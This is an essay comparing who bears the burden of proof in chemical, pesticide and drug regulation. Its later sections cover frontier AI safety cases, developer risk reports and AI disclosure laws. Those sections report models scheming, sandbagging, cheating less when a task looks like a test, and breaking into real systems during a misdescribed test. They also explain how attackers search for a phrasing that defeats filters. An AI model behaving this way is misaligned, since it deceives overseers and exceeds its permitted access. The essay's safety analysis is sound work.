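The best evidence on this question comes from chemicals, because American and European law have put the burden of proof on different parties for many of the same substances. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify any restriction on a chemical already on sale. Since 2007, the European Union has required companies to supply safety data as a condition of selling a chemical.

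### Forty years of the American rule

About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews, and companies could keep selling them untested. EPA could order tests, but it first had to find that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard without tests. EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2006), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By 2009, EPA had issued rules to control only five existing chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*.

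The count of five does not by itself prove that the burden was too heavy, because most of the 62,000 chemicals might have been harmless. Asbestos is better evidence, because everyone agreed that it causes cancer. EPA began work on it in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and banned most products containing it in 1989. The Fifth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

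Under TSCA, EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. The judges took this to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban. EPA had compared a ban only with having no new rules. The judges also relied on the *Benzene* case in saying that the agency must show an unreasonable risk.

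EPA's own estimates weakened its case. It expected the whole ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA replied that it had counted only 13 years of benefits and that many more lives would be saved later. That was very likely true, since asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, but the judges would not let EPA justify such costs with benefits it had chosen not to calculate.

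So EPA lost because it had to prove that nothing short of a ban would be adequate, not because the evidence of harm was evenly balanced. A legislature could leave the burden on the regulator and still avoid this result by requiring it to prove less.

The ban survived only for products that companies had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the ruling, EPA stopped trying to prohibit chemicals under TSCA, and people long considered the law a dead letter.

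### The 2016 reform and the rulings of 2026

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The statute, as quoted by a federal appeals court in *Labor Council v. EPA*, now requires EPA to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it is, EPA must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA can also order tests more easily than before. But for chemicals already on sale, EPA still has to show that the risk is unreasonable.

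EPA's chemical evaluations have gone slowly. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA set the scope of its first ten evaluations on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. EPA (2022) partly blamed its own failure to work out how much money and staff the reform would require. It finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and should have issued a final rule within two years, but the rule was still pending in mid-2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) reports that by April 2026 EPA was working on its third version of the procedures for these evaluations.

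In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated a 2024 EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges held that EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use separately. They also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reads the ruling as a warning that EPA needs a robust justification to dismiss information in its own record.

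The burden of proof was not the only reason for this loss. In May 2025, after a change of administration, EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its earlier legal positions, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported. A regulator that has to justify a restriction in court can weaken the restriction by defending it less vigorously.

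EPA did better in court two months later, when its asbestos rule survived an appeal. The 2024 rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) without examining EPA's evidence. Challengers bear the burden of proving that a rule injures them or their members, and none had properly done so. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to outlast an appeal. It came 47 years after EPA started work.

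A regulator may also have to justify leaving a chemical unrestricted. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE. EPA had declined to restrict the chemical in sewage sludge, wastewater and some other places, and the judges found no substantial evidence for those exceptions. Congress had written a special provision requiring EPA to restrict certain long-lasting chemicals that build up in living things, so EPA had to justify doing less.

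### "No data, no market" in Europe

Under the EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year may not sell it unless it registers the substance with safety information. REACH covers old chemicals as well as new ones, unlike the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which exempted about 62,000 chemicals already on the market.

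Companies had until May 2018 to register the last group of existing chemicals. By then they had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over*, and the European Chemicals Agency counted 21,551 different substances. EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 chemicals in its first three decades. The European and American figures are not quite comparable, because a European company can often rely on existing studies or data from a similar chemical, and the smallest producers have to supply much less. Still, the European count of substances is more than 100 times larger, which supports Alessandra Arcuri's argument that people study a risk when they cannot sell without doing so.

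In 2018 the agency checked 286 registrations in detail and found important safety information missing from 211, or 74%. It had chosen substances of possible concern, so the share across all registrations may be lower. For years the law required the agency to check only 5% of the registrations in each size band. The European Commission raised this to 20% in 2020, and the agency and the Commission planned to finish screening the registrations by 2027, twenty years after REACH took effect.

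The agency's latest report still lists data quality and late updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). According to the information portal EU Transition Pathways, the files have improved, but many substances still await full evaluation. Meanwhile, a company with a registration can normally keep selling.

REACH registration therefore works mostly as a duty to produce evidence. A company doesn't have to persuade anyone that a chemical is safe before selling it, and to restrict one, European authorities generally have to show an unacceptable risk, much as EPA does. The legal burden moves to the company only for substances on a list that nobody may use without authorisation. In 2019, in *Sweden v Commission*, the EU's General Court cancelled an authorisation for two lead-based pigments. It held that the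 applicant had to show there were no suitable alternatives, and that the Commission could not grant authorisation while that was still uncertain.

### How much of the difference comes from the burden?

Europe banned asbestos long before the United States, a fact GAO mentioned when it asked Congress to lighten EPA's burden. REACH's "no data, no market" rule cannot explain that lead, because the EU adopted its ban on chrysotile in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect.

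The two systems also differ in their budgets, their deadlines, how closely judges examine a regulator's evidence and how much weight they give to costs, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the burden of proof by comparing them. The available figures count files, tests and rules, which are only steps towards preventing illness. A chemical can have a complete file and still be dangerous, and an American company may have dropped a harmful chemical for fear of lawsuits, without any action by EPA.

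New and old chemicals in the United States make a better comparison, since the same agency handles both under the same Act. Companies have always had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but the original Act did not require a standard set of tests. GAO reported in 1994 that EPA usually had few if any test data on new chemicals and predicted their effects with mixed results. Requiring companies to notify EPA first achieved little when they could do so with almost no data.

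Since 2016, a company has had to wait for EPA to make a finding about its new chemical. EPA is supposed to take 90 days but regularly takes longer, and had 571 submissions waiting in June 2026. In the first half of the year, it found only 13 substances or organisms unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It decided that all the others might present one, which required it to impose orders. The new rule gives EPA far more control, but the delay does harm if some of the waiting chemicals are safer than the ones they would replace.

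The burden of proof alone does not seem to determine which pesticides regulators allow. The United States and the EU both require producers to show that a pesticide should be approved, but Donley (2019), a scientist at an American conservation group, counted 72 pesticides that US farmers could use outdoors and that the EU had banned or was phasing out. The United States may be too lax or the EU too strict, but the difference must come from something other than who bears the burden, such as the standard of proof or how often regulators review approvals.

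### Pesticides that are already on the market

A US pesticide maker still bears the burden of proof after EPA registers, or approves, its product. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed EPA's decision to suspend most uses of heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides that had caused tumours in laboratory mice. The manufacturer, Velsicol, and the Department of Agriculture argued that EPA should have to prove its case. The court upheld EPA's approach, under which, once there is evidence of a risk, the company must show that its pesticide's benefits outweigh the risks.

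EPA's hearing rules still require whoever wants to cancel a registration to present a case first, but place the ultimate burden of persuasion on whoever defends the registration. This arrangement is unusual. For instance, after the regulator accepted Santos's pipeline plan, the Tiwi Islanders had to prove a new risk.

Putting the burden of proof on a company has little effect until somebody opens a case. In 2007, environmental groups asked EPA to end the use on food crops of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's developing brains. In 2021, an appeals court held that EPA could not keep allowing residues on food without finding them safe. EPA then withdrew permission for all food uses, but in 2023 a different appeals court overturned that decision because EPA had not properly considered keeping some of those uses. For most of that time, farmers kept spraying chlorpyrifos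 even though the company formally had to justify it.

### Can an approval rest on the applicant's own studies?

If a company has to prove its product safe, it will usually pay for the proof. This troubled Mathieu Blaise and other French activists, who damaged cans of the weedkiller Roundup in shops in the Ariège in 2016. At their criminal trial, they argued that the EU's pesticide law broke the precautionary principle, partly because companies carried out the safety tests themselves with no independent check. The French court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the law was valid.

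In *Blaise* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that pesticide companies may supply the safety studies for their own products. The judges reasoned that an applicant who must prove safety has to provide the studies, and that the public would otherwise pay for them. The law also sets rules for how laboratories do the tests. The authorities must consider the most reliable science available, including independent research, and may not automatically give the applicant's studies more weight. The judges also said that a company must show that its product has no harmful long-term effects, and must take account of how the ingredients act together.

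The answer is reasonable, but it assumes that regulators can spot a biased study. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-funded drug and device studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, so a regulator who checks only whether a laboratory followed the rules may miss the bias.

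Studies of chemicals point the same way, though they are harder to interpret. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005) reviewed experiments on low doses of bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. Of 104 government-funded studies, 94 found an effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded ones did. The two groups also used different designs and sometimes different strains of rat, so funding was not the only difference. Benbrook (2019) compared the tests two agencies used to judge whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, damages genes. The EPA relied mainly on companies' unpublished tests, 99% of which found no damage. The World Health Organization's cancer agency relied mainly on published studies, 70% of which found damage, though some of the published studies tested the whole product instead of glyphosate alone. Benbrook has also testified for people suing over Roundup.

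A company can also leave a study out of what it submits to a regulator. Mie and Rudén (2023) looked at 35 studies of pesticides' effects on developing brains that companies had submitted to EPA, and found that the companies had not given nine of them to the European authorities. This evidence is strong because it doesn't depend on judgments about the quality of the studies. Mie and Rudén could identify the missing studies only because a second regulator, EPA, had them.

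Making the regulator prove harm instead would often leave it with no studies at all. The better remedy is to control how companies commission and report studies. Since 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority when they commission a study for an application, so that they cannot quietly drop one with a bad result. The authority also publishes the studies, and the Commission can pay for independent tests to verify them.

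### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in a chapter for the European Environment Agency, tested this claim by searching the literature for cases that other writers had called needless precaution. They found 88 and checked whether, in each one, a government had acted to prevent a suspected harm and later evidence had shown the action was unnecessary.

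Only four cases passed. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never happened. Another was the warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people. The other two concerned food irradiation and a disease of maize. The remaining cases failed for several reasons, including that the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or the government had never regulated the risk.

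This is a good answer to the critics, who presumably chose examples they thought were strong. But four in 88 can't be used as a false-alarm rate, because the 88 are not a sample of all precautionary decisions. Mistaken refusals are also much harder to discover than mistaken approvals. Suppose a regulator refuses 100 new chemicals, 60 of which would have been harmless. Nobody is exposed to any of them, so nobody learns which 60 were harmless, and no critic writes about them. If the regulator had approved all 100, the harm from the other 40 might eventually have shown up in hospital records.

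Under a rule that makes producers prove safety before they sell, most mistakes would be hidden in this way. The review is therefore better evidence about restrictions on existing products than about the rule it might seem to support.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because it forbids every option. Refusing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks, usually the new or memorable ones.

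The Fifth Circuit had made a similar complaint about the first asbestos ban. EPA had declined to assess the products that would replace asbestos, although some of the likely substitutes were known carcinogens. The court said that EPA therefore could not be sure its rule would make workplaces safer. EPA's fear that waiting for full data on every substitute would delay action against a known danger was also reasonable. A rough comparison of asbestos with its main substitutes would have avoided both problems.

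Defenders of precaution can reply that real laws do not apply to every option at once. REACH places a duty on people who sell chemicals but not on people who decline to sell them, so it does not contradict itself. This answers the charge of paralysis but not the more serious worry behind it, that the law may favour existing dangers, as when an old solvent stays on sale while its replacement waits for approval.

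Steel's reply answers that worry better. He argues that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also count against it. If the evidence that a new solvent is dangerous would count equally against the old one, the principle does not justify keeping the old one. The decision-maker then has to look for a third option, such as limited use with monitoring. Sunstein also accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that decision-makers consider the costs and the risks on all sides.

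### How the best threshold varies between diseases

Drug approval shows what happens when someone counts the harm on both sides. A US company must prove that its drug works before selling it. By convention, a trial passes only if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. Regulators use much the same threshold for mild and deadly diseases, though they make exceptions.

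Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the trial size and approval threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients. They estimated the harm from approving a useless drug, which is mainly its side effects, and from rejecting a drug that works, which is mainly the untreated disease. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes. Their reasoning matches the error-cost formula, except that they also chose how much evidence to collect.

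For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the convention. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention. The company has the burden of proof in both cases, so the thresholds differ only because of what happens to patients if the regulator is wrong.

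A threshold of 25% means that a quarter of useless drugs would pass. The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. If half of them work and trials detect 90% of those, then out of 200 drugs, 90 good ones and 25 useless ones pass, so about 22% of the approved drugs are useless. If only a tenth work, 18 good ones and 45 useless ones pass, and the useless share rises to 71%. With the usual threshold of 2.5%, that share would be 20%.

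The result therefore depends heavily on how many good drugs companies bring forward, and it rests on an assumed 50% chance that a drug works. A looser threshold could lower that chance by giving companies more reason to submit weak drugs.

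## How a safety case for a frontier AI model is built and tested

To prove that a drug works, a company must usually submit trials of a standard design, which regulators judge against a conventional threshold. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent, but some write safety cases or similar documents, using a method borrowed from British nuclear and offshore operators.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

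The author of a safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release to the public", and divides it into sub-claims that are easier to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence, such as test results, from the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. The author also has to state the assumptions and describe who will use the model, with which tools and under which safeguards. A *defeater* is a claim that, if true, would invalidate a step of the argument. The author should show that each defeater is false, or that the risk it leaves is acceptable.

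Suppose a developer claims that a new chatbot will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, and filters check the questions and answers. The case might have four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Kinds of evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Without its filters, the model helps novices little more than existing sources do | Knowledge tests, trials of novices with and without the model, expert judgement | The people in the trial tried less hard than a real attacker would |
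| The filters block most of the dangerous help the model could give | Filter error rates, attempts by skilled testers to get past the filters | Some traffic never passes through the filters |
| The developer would notice a failure and stop it in time | Monitoring records, response times in drills | The monitors check only part of the traffic |
| Nobody can get a copy of the model without its filters | Security audits, attempted break-ins by testers | An employee steals the model |

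If the first sub-claim is true, a failed filter does little damage because the model has little dangerous help to give. If that sub-claim is false, the case depends on the other three together, since good filters cannot stop someone who has stolen an unfiltered copy. The case also assumes that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the public will get the same model they tested.

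"Materially" needs a definition too. Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that measured a 1.42-fold uplift. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries less about speed-ups of that size than about models enabling people who previously could not do the work at all. An average uplift can hide such people. If a model gives one novice in a thousand a good chance of success and does not help the rest, a trial with a few dozen participants will probably miss the effect.

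Many AI safety arguments are comparative, like the first sub-claim. Lee and colleagues explain that evaluators often have no fixed right answer to measure against, so they infer that a model is safe if it is no worse than some baseline. This is dangerous when the baseline moves. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from the best model already available, ten releases in a row multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each one passed. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report avoids this problem by assessing both the total risk and the risk its models add to everyone else's.

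### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

The approach took shape in 2024. Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed "affirmative safety", under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that its risks stay below an acceptable level. Marie Buhl and colleagues said a safety case should contain objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments into types, and developers still mostly use three of them.

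In an inability argument, the developer says the model could not cause the harm even if a user, or the model itself, tried. The best test is a task that is easier than the harmful one but necessary for it, because a model that fails the easier task cannot do the harmful one. Testers have to try hard to make the model succeed, for example by giving it tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Inability arguments stop holding as models improve.

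In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous and argues that filters, monitoring and limits on access will contain it. The evidence for this must come from tests by attackers at least as skilled as the real ones. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new ways around the company's safeguards than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that had tested only with the weaker attackers would have been too confident in its filters.

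In the third type, the developer argues that the model could cause the harm but is not disposed to. Developers support this with the model's behaviour in realistic situations, studies of its internal workings, and records of what its training rewarded. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a model that behaves well only when someone is watching would pass the same tests. A large improvement can also mislead. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is good evidence that the training method helps, but a rate just under 1% could still be far too high for a model with millions of users.

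### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. If the true chance of failure per request is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a million such requests a day, that allows anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would require about three million tests without a failure.

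Most people never ask a chatbot about weapons. If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a million requests a day include 100 dangerous ones, and the same bound allows one failure every ten days. Each failure is one answer that should not have got through, and most such answers would not lead to a weapon. The calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

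Test sets often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 100 scenarios, each worded 30 ways, and the safeguards always treat every wording of a scenario alike. The developer then effectively has 100 tests, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

Adversaries cause a bigger problem because they search for a request that works, learning from each refusal, rather than picking requests at random from the test set. Even if each attempt had a fixed, independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then tell others what worked. A single phrasing that defeats the filters every time would barely affect the average failure rate across all possible phrasings, so 3,000 tests would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who learned it could use it to defeat the filters.

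The way people use a model also changes after release. Customers connect it to new tools, give it longer tasks and discover uses that nobody tested. Lee and colleagues add that a business that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes, so it cannot keep using the version it assessed. The bound applies only to the version and conditions that the testers used.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

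In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument's two branches. The first is that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human expert. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

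The logic gives the case some protection against error, since the model is safe if either inability finding is right. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a model that deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging) could make both findings wrong at once, raising the chance of error to as much as 10%. The reviewers complained that Google DeepMind offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

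Six reviewers worked on the case about one day a week for three months, with little contact with the company. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points. They also found that it did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The paper was also unclear about what system it covered, because it referred to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

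Barrett and colleagues' best objection concerns the first branch. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues found two counterexamples, both accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

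The second example is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the first is enough to support their point. At CrowdStrike, one harmful change got through ordinary checks without anyone trying to hide it. A scheming model with the same kind of access might need to get only one harmful change past the checks. The company could answer that it gives its models less access, but it would have to describe that access in the safety case.

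The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the tests Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real deployment. Readers can easily miss this difference in a long document because the same test results are used as evidence for both claims.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for approving a deployment, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to approve one or had written it only as research. The case did well by the standards of a research paper, but a regulator would need most of what the reviewers found missing. Their single round of comments took four person-months of work.

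### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but builds them from claims and evidence in much the same way. In a pilot report in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and an external one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

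METR has since reviewed several more of these reports, with mixed results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from AI automating research as very low, but left open whether the risk was in fact low. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers would have to specify what follows from such a finding.

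Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers would reject. It combines all three types of argument. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient. It now rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

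Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but doubts others. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that it could limit the harm even from widespread misalignment that it had failed to detect. Mowshowitz replies that a company that has missed the problem is unlikely to have dealt with it. He also notes, as Anthropic acknowledges, that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. Nobody has strictly defined "low" and "very low", so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still choose different ratings.

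On automated research, METR and Anthropic now agree about the risk but may disagree about a threshold. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress, and it wants certain security and monitoring measures ready by then. It considers the threshold an early warning and believed its models were still below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That doubt might be enough to defeat Anthropic's claim if Anthropic had to prove that its models were below the threshold, but not enough if METR had to prove that they were above it.

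METR published that review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered. It had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that it had done so. The terms were weaker for the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review to be published. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

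METR has also tried writing the assessment itself instead of reviewing the company's version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. An outside author has less reason to reach a reassuring conclusion but still depends on the companies for access.

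### How far the evidence can be trusted

A safety case can have sound logic and still fail because its facts are wrong. Anthropic's biological filters are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on conversations with contractors who rated the models' answers. The 133 million exchanges involved about 50,000 people. Mowshowitz explains that the filters did not run because a label marked the traffic as internal.

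This is the defeater in the second row of the table above. Attacks on the filters would not have revealed it, even if every attack had failed, because those attacks test how well the filters work when they are on. Anthropic assessed the biological risk as low but not negligible and worried that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. To find them, a developer has to check what share of all traffic passes through its filters.

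The test environment can also differ from its description. An outside partner built some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The tests were connected to the internet, and Claude broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. The wider search makes the final count much more credible, but the company began it only after the first search had missed an incident.

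Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, since a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade. Anthropic disclosed in August that its graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes it checked for Claude Mythos Preview, and in 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had believed it had removed almost all such exposure. It thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor.

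Monitoring involves a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. Anthropic's automated monitors flag far more conversations than its staff can read, so a second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the company's tests, this stage also removed most of the real problems. A safety case that cited only the first stage's detection rate would greatly overstate how many real problems reach a human reviewer.

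Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, including cheating, then gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented the tasks as a test for cheating. A developer that ran the tasks only in that form would have underestimated how much the model cheats.

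### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field that developed safety cases, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term but left out much of the method. They mainly object that a typical AI safety case starts when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they argue mainly from design decisions they made to prevent particular failures. An AI equivalent would explain what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose one training method over another, then continue through release until the model is retired.

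Barrett and colleagues make a related criticism of Google DeepMind's case, that it covered the model but not the organisation around it. Anthropic's disclosures support both critiques. A misapplied label switched off the biological filters, and filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. An audit of how the company works might catch such mistakes, which tests of a finished model are unlikely to find. Wasil and colleagues had already asked in 2024 for evidence about security and safety culture as well as the model.

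Feakins and colleagues also criticise a 2024 framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on test results, with no argument linking the two. A reviewer would use that argument to check whether the tests were hard enough and whether "no risk" should be "no risk that we found".

Their own proposals are less complete. They point out that the risk seems infinite if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, and they would handle this with the British test of what is reasonably practicable. But that test excuses a developer from a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so somebody would still have to put a finite value on the loss.

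They also sketch how a developer might deal with weapons information. The developer cannot remove everything relevant from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a further training method for those that still get through, and names someone who accepts the remaining risk, which makes it clear who is responsible. But the developer still has to show how well each step works, mostly with the kinds of tests in which reviewers have already found weaknesses.

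Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts that developers should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, since someone who has to conclude that a system is safe will tend to look for support for that conclusion, as happened with the Nimrod case. But evidence presented without an argument is harder to challenge. Barrett and colleagues could search for counterexamples to Google DeepMind's premise about stealth only because the company had written it down.

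A newer concern is that an AI system might write the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that writing a good case used to show that its writers understood the system. An AI-generated case can be coherent without anyone at the company understanding it, and commercial pressure leaves less time to check. They would therefore require whoever approves a deployment to show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say which parts they don't understand. The researchers have designed such tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

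## Who must prove what under current and proposed AI rules

No American or European law requires a frontier developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Existing laws impose weaker duties. A developer meets a duty to disclose by truthfully reporting what it does about risk. A duty to justify requires the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody has to judge whether the explanation is adequate. American states mostly require only disclosure, while the European Union also requires some justification.

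### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

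SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could comply by publishing a framework with a lax threshold and meeting it. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general must then prove the violation in court, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that many frontier developers already followed. That limits how much the law can change their behaviour, although a developer that drops a practice must now publish its reasons.

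SB 53 does reverse the burden of proof in one place, when a developer dismisses an employee who reported a danger. If the employee shows on the ordinary civil standard that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. This is stronger proof than California requires from a developer that releases a model.

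*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it, so that later laws can rest on better information. This is a reasonable first step, but each company still has a lot of freedom to choose its tests, and so to decide what evidence there is to disclose.

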